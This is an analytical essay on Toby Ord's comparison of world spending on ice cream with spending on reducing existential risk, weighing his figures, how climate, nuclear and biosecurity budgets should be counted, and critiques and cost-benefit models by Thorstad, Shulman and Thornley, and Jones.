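# Toby Ord's Comparison of Spending on Ice Cream and on Existential Risk

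## What Ord claimed and the figures behind it

Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher who specialises in ethics, was working at Oxford University when he published *The Precipice* (2020), a book about the risks that could end human history or ruin it for good. His earlier work dealt with global health and poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, a society for people who pledge part of their income to effective charities, and helped to start effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. In the second chapter of *The Precipice*, he remarks that humanity spends more each year on ice cream than on making sure that its own technologies do not destroy it. The amount spent on preventing such destruction is harder to look up than the amount spent on ice cream.

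Ord defines existential risks as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". These include extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a worldwide tyranny that nobody can escape. The loss must be permanent. The Black Death killed between a fifth and a half of the people of Europe but would not qualify, because European civilisation carried on. Governments spend a great deal on disasters from which people would recover, so much of the dispute over Ord's comparison is about how much of that money to count.

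Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. His figure for artificial intelligence alone is 1 in 10, more than for all other risks combined. The risk he has in mind is an AI as generally capable as people, whose makers have failed to align its goals with their own. He puts natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000. These are his best guesses from the evidence he had, and he warns readers not to treat them as completely objective. People also misreport them. In a speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, a minister gave the 1 in 6 as the odds of human extinction. Ord's number also covers unrecoverable collapse and permanent tyranny, so his figure for extinction alone would have to be lower.

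### The wording of the claim

Before the ice cream comparison, Ord makes two smaller ones, about biological weapons and AI research. He then concedes that it is hard to work out exactly how much the world spends on reducing existential risk, but says he can state with confidence that we spend more money every year on ice cream than on ensuring that the technologies we develop do not destroy us. This wording is translated back into English from the authorised Japanese translation of the chapter.

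In the chapter, Ord ranks the two sums but gives neither a total for existential risk spending nor a ratio. He also limits the claim to technology, a limit that later versions drop. By April 2020, AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) had reported Ord's observation that we spend fewer "resources" on preventing existential catastrophe in general than on ice cream. Ord himself used the broad version in *How can we save the world?* (2021), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, where he compared spending on ice cream with spending on "existential risk reduction" as a whole. He said that the comparison held on basically any reasonable accounting.

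The broad version makes the stronger claim because it also counts money spent against natural hazards. In practice that adds little. The European Space Agency's Hera mission, part of an effort to learn how to deflect asteroids, cost roughly $398 million over several years. If Ord's estimates are anywhere near right, natural hazards account for less than a thousandth of the total risk, so leaving them out excludes almost none of the risk he is worried about. Climate change is a bigger complication, because warming is a by-product of technology and it is debatable whether money spent on it goes towards stopping "the technologies we develop" from destroying us. The phrase "any reasonable accounting" needs more defence than the sentence in the book did.

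### Sixty billion dollars against less than one

For the ice cream, Ord's endnote relies on IMARC, a market research firm, which put the world market at $60 billion in 2018.

Ord says elsewhere in the book that humanity spends less than 0.001% of gross world product on targeted efforts to reduce existential risk. "Targeted" efforts are those intended to reduce existential risk, not those that reduce it as a side effect. Gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year, was about $86 trillion in 2018, and 0.001% of that is $860 million. The $60 billion spent on ice cream is about 70 times as much.

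Since Ord gives 0.001% as an upper limit, the factor was at least 70 on his figures. It was probably a good deal higher, because the only large item he gives a dollar figure for in the chapter, work on existential risk from AI, came to tens of millions of dollars. People spent about 0.07% of gross world product on ice cream, and targeted spending would have had to grow at least seventyfold to reach even that small share.

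Ord gives a single figure for ice cream spending in an endnote, but the amount is uncertain. Market researchers' estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from about $32 billion to about $121 billion. Much of the difference probably comes from how firms define the market, including whether they count frozen yoghurt and sorbet, whether they include scoops sold in parlours and restaurants, and whether they use the shop price or what the manufacturer received. For Ord's purposes, "what we spend" ought to mean the price customers paid, wherever they ate the ice cream, which favours a broad count.

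The comparison holds across the differing estimates of ice cream spending as long as existential risk spending stays below $860 million. Even the lowest recent estimate for ice cream is 37 times that amount. The spread in the estimates matters quite a lot, but only if one counts existential risk spending generously.

### What counts as spending on existential risk

Ord's comparison depends mainly on how much climate spending is counted, because that spending totals hundreds of billions of dollars a year worldwide. Ord explained why he leaves most of it out when Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, asked him what share of its resources humanity should devote to preserving the long-term future. Most of the money, he said, goes to work that does not treat climate change as an existential risk. There is almost no study of warming above six degrees, where he thinks most of the existential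 risk lies. So it did not seem to him "quite fair to count all of that".

Ord argues that not all climate spending should count as spending on existential risk, but his comparison requires a stronger claim. If the world spent $600 billion a year on climate, a tenth of that would match IMARC's figure for ice cream. For the comparison to hold on any reasonable accounting, every reasonable estimate of the share that counts would have to be below a tenth. Discounting climate spending by half, or even four-fifths, would not be enough.

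The argument itself also has a problem, which is that ordinary climate policy shifts the whole range of outcomes, including the extreme end, even if the people cutting emissions don't have a ten-degree world in mind. The best evidence for this comes from Ord. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave about four years after the book, he reviewed how the main risks had changed. Climate scientists had used four standard pathways for future greenhouse gas levels, and many of the direst predictions assumed the worst one. By the time of the talk, it was clear that the world was heading for somewhere between the two lowest. Ord still held that much of the existential risk lies in the worst cases, but he pointed out that a move towards the middle of the range makes them less likely. He said "Our actions lowered the risk," giving humanity's response to climate change part of the credit.

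Ordinary climate science also bears on the extremes. A key unknown is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level. When Ord wrote the book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. That left about a 1 in 6 chance of warming above that range, and Ord says much of the existential risk came from that possibility. The panel has since narrowed the range to between 2.5 and 4 degrees. The research showed how likely the extreme scenarios are, although, as Ord says, it did not make anyone safer, because the climate's actual sensitivity had not changed. Nobody would have classified the research as work on existential risk.

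Ord's reason is sound if the question is what people are trying to do with the money, since few climate budgets are meant to prevent the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. But it does not show that the money has no effect on existential risk, and by his own later account some of it has reduced that risk. How much is hard to say. Ord finds it difficult to see how even six or ten degrees of warming could destroy humanity, and if he is right, a very large climate budget may have reduced existential risk only slightly.

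The same problem arises with nuclear weapons, though the sums are smaller. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within effective altruism, thought that the world probably spends $10 billion a year or more on preventing nuclear war, and lowered this to between $1 billion and $10 billion to adjust for quality. Even the bottom of that range is above $860 million, so Ord's 0.001% can be right only if he excludes most of the spending on preventing nuclear war.

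There is some case for leaving out spending on nuclear risk. Ord said in the talk that he knew of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with present arsenals to human extinction, and no solid story about how such a war would end civilisation permanently. There is also little work on the worst outcomes. According to the book's second chapter, only two climate model predictions for a full-scale war between the United States and Russia have been published since 1991. Budget labels can also mislead. The largest grant under "nuclear issues" in one database of peace and security grants paid for storing spent fuel in Maryland.

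Ord's argument about climate applies poorly to nuclear war. Someone can study moderate warming and learn little about extreme warming, but a treaty or hotline that prevents a nuclear war from starting prevents the worst possible war as well as lesser ones. If any ordinary safety spending belongs in the total, spending to prevent nuclear war does. Independent groups' work on arms reduction qualifies most clearly, but it has been shrinking. The MacArthur Foundation provided about 45% of the field's funding before it withdrew.

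Spending on pandemic preparedness is larger still. A commenter on *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the Council on Strategic Risks, a research organisation, for a figure of about $23 billion in American biosecurity spending in 2023, including military programmes. The commenter was correcting the post, which had treated a five-year White House request of $88.2 billion as a yearly budget. Ord's main biological worry is an engineered pathogen, and much preparedness money goes to outbreaks that could never end civilisation. But the defences he most favours would work against both. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect organisms nobody was looking for. It would help a hospital diagnose a puzzling patient and would also detect a new biological weapon. Cleaner indoor air slows the spread of both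 influenza and engineered viruses. Spending on either defence should arguably count even if the spender wasn't thinking about human extinction.

The $10 billion for nuclear war and the $23 billion for biosecurity in one country add up to $33 billion. That is a little over half of IMARC's ice cream figure and just above the lowest of the recent estimates. The comparison is imprecise because the years do not match and the categories are rough, but a generous count of spending on existential risk can match spending on ice cream even if it leaves out climate money.

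A serious problem with counting money by its effects is that the rule has no natural stopping point. Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential risk more likely without being one itself, and his leading example is war between great powers. He guesses that if people knew there would be no such war in the next hundred years, the total risk would fall from about 16% to about 14.5%, a bigger change than removing almost any single hazard would bring. By that reasoning, much of the world's diplomacy counts as existential risk reduction. A defence ministry could also argue that spending on its nuclear weapons should count because they deter attack, but the total would then include the weapons that create the danger and would no longer measure what Ord was asking about.

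This seems a better defence of the narrow count than the one Ord gave. Counting by aim produces some odd results, as with the sequencing laboratory, but somebody could in principle add up the total, and it would measure how much people spend because they are worried about losing humanity's future. In 2018 that was far less than they spent on ice cream, whichever market researcher's estimate is used. Ice cream spending was very probably smaller, though, than total spending on things that happen to make an existential catastrophe less likely.

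### The treaty office and the restaurant

Just before the ice cream comparison, Ord makes a smaller one about biological weapons, which avoids part of this trouble because it concerns a single office. The Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons, and the office that looks after it, the Implementation Support Unit, had a budget of $1.4 million a year. That was half the $2.8 million a year it cost to run an average McDonald's restaurant, a figure Ord took from the company's annual report for 2018.

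Anyone can check both numbers in the source documents, and the office's purpose is clear. But the comparison is narrow. The unit is a small secretariat, and governments do most of their work against biological weapons at home, through their own health agencies and armed forces. The United States spent $23 billion on biosecurity in 2023, some 16,000 times the unit's budget. Ord's figure is good evidence that governments had given their joint office for the ban very little money, but it is a poor guide to their total spending on biological threats.

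## Whether low spending shows that existential risk is neglected

Ord uses the ice cream comparison as evidence that the world neglects existential risk. In effective altruism, a problem counts as neglected when few resources go to it, which people take as a sign that extra money would achieve a lot. The comparison is one part of an argument that Ord completes in the surrounding chapter. He argues that the world should spend more on prevention because the stakes are very large, current spending is tiny compared with spending on a trivial luxury, and the risk is not so small or so hard to reduce that spending this little makes sense.

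The comparison supports only the claim that spending on existential risk is tiny. The argument that existential risk is neglected depends mostly on the claim that spending so little is unreasonable, because there can be good reasons to spend almost nothing on something. For example, nobody considers it neglect that governments don't pay for defences against an invasion from Mars.

There is little published criticism of the ice cream comparison itself. The philosopher David Thorstad mentions it with some sympathy in *High risk, low reward* (2023), although he has written at length against longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Objections to the argument come mainly from wider disputes about existential risk.

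### Why Ord expects the world to underspend

Ord's main explanation comes from economics. Clean air is a public good: everyone in a place benefits from it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Markets supply such goods badly, so governments usually step in. Protection from existential risk is a public good for the whole planet, so governments face the same problem as markets. If Britain acted alone, it would bear the full cost, but its citizens, who are less than 1% of the world's people, would receive only about a hundredth of the benefit. Ord puts the fraction at 1/50 for Russia, 1/20 for the United States and 1/5 for China. Each country would therefore prefer to let the others pay. *Existential Risks* (2017), a report from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, also predicted that nations would underinvest for this reason.

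The free riding also extends over time. Most of the people who would benefit have not been born, so Ord thinks that even a united world might undervalue protecting them.

He also gives political and psychological reasons. Politicians focus on elections and the news cycle, and campaigns for a policy succeed most easily when its benefits go to a small group with a strong reason to fight for it. When Ord raised existential risk with senior politicians and officials, they were genuinely concerned but felt that the subject was above their pay grade. People also judge how likely something is by how easily they remember examples, and nobody remembers an existential catastrophe. Their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the size of a disaster either, so they tend to treat a nuclear war that kills millions and one that kills thousands of times as many as the same thing. In the Australian Treasury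 speech, the minister described a similar habit among economists, who model shocks from which output and population recover.

These explanations make underspending on a real risk unsurprising, but they don't show that the risk is real. Spending would also be low if people had correctly judged the risk to be negligible. Ord says that if astronomers found an asteroid with a 10% chance of wiping out humanity later this century, nobody would debate whether to build a defence. He infers that people neglect existential risk because they don't believe in it, not because they think humanity isn't worth saving. That seems right, but it doesn't show that their disbelief is mistaken.

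### The formula for an extra dollar

According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the usual method for comparing problems in about 2013, at a branch of the charity evaluator GiveWell that later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. An early post by GiveWell applied it to political causes. It asked how much good a victory would do, how likely a victory was, and how crowded the area already was. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived a similar formula for research, and 80,000 Hours adopted a quantitative version. It multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness:

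good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done by one more dollar, which economists call the marginal return. If a problem already receives R dollars a year, one more dollar increases its resources by a fraction 1/R, so neglectedness is 1/R.

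Suppose that each doubling of spending solves the same share of the problem, so that going from $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion achieves as much as going from $60 billion to $120 billion. Total good then grows as k × ln R, where R is spending and k is a constant, and the marginal return is k/R. An extra dollar therefore does 100 times as much good when the world spends $0.6 billion as when it spends $60 billion.

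People usually expect diminishing returns because the best opportunities are taken first. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefit of work on a problem of unknown difficulty often grows roughly logarithmically. The hundredfold figure depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* discusses a more general curve, on which the marginal return is proportional to 1 divided by R to some power. A power of 1 gives logarithmic returns. Open Philanthropy used 0.375 in 2021 to model GiveWell's giving, which would reduce the smaller budget's advantage from 100 times to less than 6. The right power for existential risk could be quite different.

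The formula does not include spending on ice cream. The $60 billion in the example matches the size of the ice cream market, but it represents a much larger budget for reducing existential risk. If everybody gave up ice cream tomorrow and saved the money, the next dollar spent on existential risk would do just as much good as it does today, so the comparison does not measure marginal returns. It does show that the world could afford to spend far more on its own survival without giving up anything vital, and it makes the world's priorities look odd.

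Even R is only a rough guide to them. If we knew what the next dollar would buy, we wouldn't need to know how much had already been spent. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours and the wider movement give neglectedness too much weight. 80,000 Hours' own *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect a problem "for bad reasons".

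### Whether the risk is small

Low spending would make sense if the risk were far lower than Ord thinks. Thorstad holds that claims of a large near-term risk from AI or engineered pathogens are implausible at the outset, and that their defenders haven't produced enough evidence to overcome that implausibility. *Critical Review of The Precipice* also questions Ord's estimates for both risks.

One reply is that a much smaller risk could still deserve more money. If Ord's estimate were 100 times too high, the chance of catastrophe this century would be 1 in 600. A chance of extinction that size would mean about 13 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. According to the review, someone could argue this way, but the exact probabilities matter, partly because Ord's central thesis is that the present danger is uniquely high.

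In his most original objection, Thorstad accepts a high estimate of the risk and uses it to argue against the conclusion. He takes a simple model from Ord in which each century of human survival has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v when the risk is 20% per century. Eliminating only this century's risk would raise that to 5v. If the risk were 0.1% per century, it would raise the value from 999v to 1,000v. The gain is v in both cases, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of v, however high the risk was.

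Under different assumptions, reducing risk is often worth less when the risk is high. If each century is better than the last by a constant amount, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 50 centuries when the risk is 0.2%, but only half a century when it is 20%. Even cutting the risk by 10% in every future century is worth just five-ninths of a century when the risk is 20%. Humanity probably won't last long at that level of risk, so saving it once doesn't add much to its future.

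This changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk in each of two centuries, and the risk then falls permanently to 0.01% per century. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 160 centuries. The same cut is worth three centuries if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, and a tenth of a century if it lasts 50. Thorstad calls the belief in a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety the "time of perils hypothesis", after a phrase used by the astronomer Carl Sagan.

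Thorstad thinks the arguments for such a sharp fall in risk are weak. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad says Ord gives little detail about how this would cut the risk so sharply. Settling other planets would help against asteroids but much less against hostile AI or engineered pathogens. Thorstad has a higher opinion of an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people in the model get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources well shifts them towards safety. But in the model the risk comes from consumption, when the main dangers come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies allocate resources well, which Ord says they fail to do.

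This is a problem for Ord, because the better he explains why humanity neglects its safety, the less reason there is to expect it to become safe soon. He answers that existential risk is too new for moral traditions to have absorbed it. Environmentalism entered international politics only about twenty years before he was born, yet it was central to his own moral education. This shows that attitudes can change quickly, but reducing risk from 20% to 0.01% per century, a factor of 2,000, would take much more than a change of attitudes. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, which is a large omission because AI accounts for most of the risk on Ord's figures.

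The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies that the time of perils hypothesis need not be probable, because even a 1% chance of enormous stakes makes the expected stakes enormous. On Thorstad's numbers, a 1% chance of a gain worth 160 centuries is worth 1.6 centuries, 16 times the gain in the simple model. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad answers that people can invent any number of scenarios with vast stakes, most of which deserve almost no credence, so defenders of the hypothesis must argue for the 1%. The hypothesis combines the strong claims that risk is very high now, will soon fall by several orders of magnitude, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years or more. Yetter-Chappell responds that he was explaining how expected value works, and that Thorstad's paper called the evidence inconclusive without arguing that the probability was negligible.

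Yetter-Chappell is right that "inconclusive" isn't enough, but Thorstad is also right that 1% needs a defence. In the 160-century case, the hypothesis adds less than the simple model's tenth of a century if its probability is below about 1 in 1,600, and neither of them has shown whether the probability is higher or lower than that.

The argument from ice cream doesn't require settling this, however. On Thorstad's simple model, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth as much as ten years of life for everyone on Earth, or about 80 billion years of human life. That would be a bargain at $60 billion. Thorstad accepts that work on existential risk could be quite valuable at the current margin, but he disputes the claim that its value is astronomical. He also gives the example of an action that lowers the risk by a trillionth, which, with eight billion people alive, is worth less than one year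 of one person's life. Whether more spending makes sense therefore depends on how much the money would reduce the risk.

### Whether money would reduce it

Sometimes a problem attracts little money because nobody knows how to solve it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of ill health worldwide. Few institutes try to prevent its underlying causes, partly because many scientists think the task is extremely hard.

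Ord offers little evidence that existential risks are easier to reduce. Where people have no idea which risks are more tractable, he proposes dividing resources according to how much each contributes to total risk. This rule for dividing a budget gives no reason to think that a bigger budget would work. Some safety research could also increase risk. Thorstad points out that Ord opposes research into deflecting asteroids because the same technology could direct one towards Earth.

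*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* replies that if returns are roughly logarithmic, one problem is unlikely to be more than 100 times as tractable as another, unless the first is unusually easy or the second has no feasible plan of attack. But a hundredfold disadvantage in tractability would still cancel the hundredfold advantage that a problem with a $0.6 billion budget has over one with a $60 billion budget. A sceptic about aligning advanced AI would also say that there is no feasible plan for doing it, so the 100x limit would not apply.

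Experience gives some reason to doubt judgments that a problem is hopeless. In *Strategic Cause Selection*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) says that it gives tractability somewhat less weight than in its early years, because tractability is hard to judge over the medium term. It cites its early support for the movement to build more housing, which later won major reforms in New York and California. But housing reform had been tried before, and tractability is harder to judge in a field with no successes to copy. The case for spending more on existential risk is strongest where someone can name the work the money would fund.

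### Governments that count only the living

Governments might also be spending the right amount for their goals. A government that cares only about people alive today would ignore the future generations who matter so much to Ord, so a budget he thinks is far too small might be enough for its purposes.

Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden published a model in 2025 that helps to test whether low spending shows neglect. Its policymakers have a fixed budget for preventing disasters and want as many living people as possible to survive. Each dollar spent against a disaster lowers its probability, but by less than the dollar before. The policymakers do best when the last dollar saves the same expected number of lives wherever they spend it, since otherwise they could save more by moving money. If extinction would kill everybody and a pandemic would kill 10%, the last dollar must therefore lower the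 probability of the pandemic ten times as much as it lowers the probability of extinction. A small budget for preventing extinction would then be a sign that extra money there does little, not that the risk is neglected.

A longtermist, who also values future people, would judge the same spending differently. In the model, the value they place on an extra dollar spent against a disaster is proportional to the share of all present and future lives the disaster would destroy, divided by the share of present lives it would destroy. This ratio is 1 for extinction and close to 0 for a pandemic after which the population fully recovers. A longtermist would therefore want to move money towards preventing extinction, even though the policymakers had made no mistake by their own standards.

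Alexandrie and Eden's main point is that the population may not recover. If a nuclear war killed half the world's people and destroyed half its capital, each survivor would have as much capital as before. Wages would stay the same, and in standard economic models people would choose to have the same number of children. The population would permanently be half of what it would have been without the war. The ratio for such a war is 1, the same as for extinction, so longtermists would have no special reason to spend their next dollar on preventing extinction.

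The model provides only a limited defense of low spending. It takes the total budget as given, so it can't show that the total is high enough, and spending on ice cream competes with that total. It also assumes that policymakers divide the money perfectly, but Ord's explanations give reasons to think they don't.

The free-rider problem alone would produce a shortfall even if governments cared only about the living. If returns are logarithmic, a government that pays the whole cost but counts only its own share of the benefit would stop spending at that same share of the ideal total. On Ord's fractions, China would stop at a fifth and the United States at a twentieth. If China behaved as the theory predicts, the world would spend about a fifth of the ideal amount. That is a serious failure, but only short-sighted politics or bad judgement would explain a much larger gap. Shulman and Thornley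 argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing catastrophe, without appealing to longtermism. If so, governments can't defend their present budgets by saying that they serve only the living.

### Who chose the ice cream

A general objection, which no particular critic seems to have made against Ord, is that nobody decided to spend $60 billion on ice cream. Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* quotes a sentence in which "humanity" "spends more on ice cream every year", but humanity has no shared budget. Billions of people each bought something for themselves, at an average of about $8 per person a year, and each got the full benefit. A person who spent the $8 on preventing extinction would receive almost none of the benefit. Somebody could therefore care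 far more about human survival than about ice cream and still spend the money on ice cream.

Ord defends treating humanity as a single agent. People already speak of what a company or a nation wants, and he thinks that viewing humanity the same way reveals failings such as imprudence, though he concedes that groups are less coherent than individuals. He has a better reply in his own account of public goods, which predicts that people will buy plenty of what benefits them personally and too little of what protects everyone. The objection is therefore a reason not to read the comparison as proof of frivolous values, but millions of sensible purchases can still leave work on existential risk underfunded.

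A comparison within one field avoids much of the difficulty. Just before the ice cream line, Ord compares the tens of millions of dollars spent on reducing existential risk from AI with the billions spent on making AI more capable. Companies and governments choose sums like these deliberately, and the money for capabilities pays for the technology that creates the risk.

### Safety without a budget

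Another general objection is that much of what keeps humanity safe costs little or nothing. A state that decides not to develop a biological weapon saves money. A government that bans a dangerous experiment pays only the salaries of the people who enforce the ban, and the main burden falls on those who must give up the experiment. Thorstad makes the related point that slowing the growth of technology might achieve much of the possible reduction in existential risk. Such a slowdown could cost the world a great deal in lost income without adding to targeted spending.

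Low spending is still some evidence of low effort, because negotiating treaties and enforcing regulations require paid staff. But it is weaker evidence for existential risk than for a problem like malaria, where progress depends on buying nets and medicines.

80,000 Hours allows for part of this in its version of the framework. It scores a problem by the number of staff and active supporters as well as by money, and uses whichever measure shows the most effort. It usually counts only direct work by people trying to solve the problem, then adjusts for everything else under tractability, because doubling the direct effort solves less of the problem when most progress comes from other sources. If restraint and regulation already account for most of the reduction in risk, an extra dollar of targeted spending will achieve less than one would expect from a small R.

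## How much ought to be spent

The ice cream comparison implies that the world spends too little on existential risk, but it does not show how much would be enough. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests increasing targeted spending at least a hundredfold, until the world spends more on securing its potential than on ice cream. He adds that 1% of gross world product might be a good longer-term target. On 2018 figures, a hundred times his upper limit for current spending would be $86 billion, and 1% of gross world product would be $860 billion. Actual spending was probably well below his upper limit, so a hundredfold increase might not have reached the ice cream level. From $200 million, for instance, it would have reached only $20 billion.

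The ice cream level is a memorable marker, but Ord doesn't present it as an estimate of what safety would cost. When Greenberg asked him on Clearer Thinking in 2021 what share of its resources humanity should spend, he answered "I honestly don't know", because it wasn't clear how quickly returns would diminish. He repeated the ice cream target and thought "a percent or a few percent" of world product might come later. Beyond that, he had no idea what the money would buy. He said people working on existential risk were used to asking how to spend another million dollars and had hardly considered how to spend a billion or ten billion a year. Large foundations were already struggling to find good grants. The difficulty was absorptive capacity, the amount of money a field can use productively in a given period.

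### Whether longtermism sets a limit

The writer Jim Holt reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in February 2021, though Ord later referred to it as a New York Times review. Holt found Ord's practical proposals reasonable and cheap, but complained that Ord's principles would justify spending vastly more.

Holt's model is much like the one Thorstad takes from Ord, with a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century. Humanity can then expect to last six centuries, so if each is worth V, its future is worth 6V. Permanently halving the risk would raise that to 12V. Removing all human-made risks would leave only natural risks of 1 in 10,000 per century and raise it to 10,000V. The safer humanity becomes, the more it gains from further safety, so Holt sees no point "short of bankruptcy" at which to stop spending.

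This escalation depends on the reductions being permanent, since eliminating only this century's risk adds at most V. Even with permanent reductions, the escalation ends when more spending no longer reduces risk. If we cannot reduce natural risks, no amount of spending can raise the value above 10,000V. But Holt is right that the required spending could be enormous, since a gain of thousands of centuries would seem to justify giving up almost everything in this one.

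Shulman and Thornley make a similar complaint about the argument that losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. A government acting on it might adopt policies that voters would not accept, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies where people live permanently and train to restart civilisation.

Ord replied that valuing people equally whenever they live doesn't commit anyone to unlimited sacrifice. Most people already think everyone matters equally regardless of race or birthplace, but don't conclude that governments may demand everything from their citizens. A longtermist can accept limits on what morality demands of people, and stricter limits on what they may force others to give up. Ord also thinks many other moral views treat extinction as especially bad. Someone might feel, for example, that it would be terrible to belong to the generation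 that broke a chain of 10,000 generations.

This answers the charge of inconsistency but doesn't settle how much to spend. The response he got was that a government can't use such arguments to work out how much an intervention must reduce risk, per billion dollars, to be worth funding. Holt's alternative doesn't specify an amount either. He borrows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that our lives would lose much of their point if humanity were about to end, and concludes that we should pay enough to give our projects a future.

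### A budget for the living

Shulman and Thornley estimate how much ought to be spent without counting the benefits to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next hundred years they use Ord's risk estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, which combine to 17%. If the risk is constant, that is about 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

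They then estimate that a list of precautions would cost the United States under $400 billion over ten years, and assume that these would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value these lives using the value of a statistical life, the sum governments use to value a small reduction in the risk of death. Officials estimate it from evidence such as the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

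The weak part of the argument is the estimate that the precautions would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and claiming that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. The precautions would break even if they reduced the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or a thirtieth of the decade's risk. If the true risk were a tenth of what Shulman and Thornley assume, the precautions would have to remove a third of it to break even.

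Most of the budget doesn't depend on this judgement, however. The listed items come to $319.6 billion, almost $300 billion of it for biological threats, including vaccine development and a network to monitor water and sewage for new pathogens. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If the biological measures cut the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8%, they would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than their yearly cost. A government could therefore buy nearly the whole package without believing in existential risk. On Ord's narrow count, little of that money would qualify as targeted spending. AI accounts for more than half of the assumed risk but gets at most $10 billion over the decade.

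Ord thought his own advice was close to theirs, since $400 billion is about 2% of a year's American GDP. But the money would cover ten years, which makes it about 0.2% of GDP a year. That is much closer to his ice cream target of about 0.1% of gross world product than to his longer-term target of 1%.

The package passes this test, but there are cheaper ways to save lives. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about five million people worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is a cut of 0.5 points, which would lower the cost to $16,000 each. Charities that GiveWell recommends save a life for roughly $5,000. A donor who cared equally about everyone alive, and gave no weight to future people, would do better to buy malaria nets. The calculation suits a government deciding how to protect its own citizens.

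Shulman and Thornley also argue that spending far more than this budget would achieve little, because precautions make one another less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Halving one of these chances lowers the overall risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other lowers it by only a quarter of a point. In Holt's arithmetic the second halving is worth twice as much as the first, because he assumes that every later century becomes safer too. A treaty might have lasting effects like this, but sewage monitoring protects people only while somebody keeps paying for it, so steeply falling returns seem more realistic for most of this package.

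They make one allowance for longtermism. Refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation would do little for most people now alive, so governments should fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future. Even $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

### Jones's calculation for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI alone. He starts with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He doesn't claim this was the right amount, but the sacrifice shows that people will pay a lot to avoid death.

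American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). If the risk falls within the next two decades, that amount spread over that period comes to around 5% of GDP a year.

This is what it would be worth paying to remove the risk completely. Since money may not achieve that, Jones adds a term for effectiveness. In his model, the best budget satisfies

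s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With what he considers cautious values (0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v), the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the best budget is a little under 1.8% of GDP.

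For his main results, he assumes that the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1% and that spending could remove up to half of it. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The best budget in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

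Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other unknowns. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. Andrew Leigh, the minister who gave the Australian Treasury speech, cites a figure above 8% as Jones's baseline, but the baseline is 15.8%. At least 1% of GDP was worth spending in 65.1% of the simulations, and the best budget was zero in 33.1%. This happens when the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. With the other baseline values unchanged, the best budget falls to zero if the risk is 0.1%, or if spending a year's GDP is only a fifth as effective.

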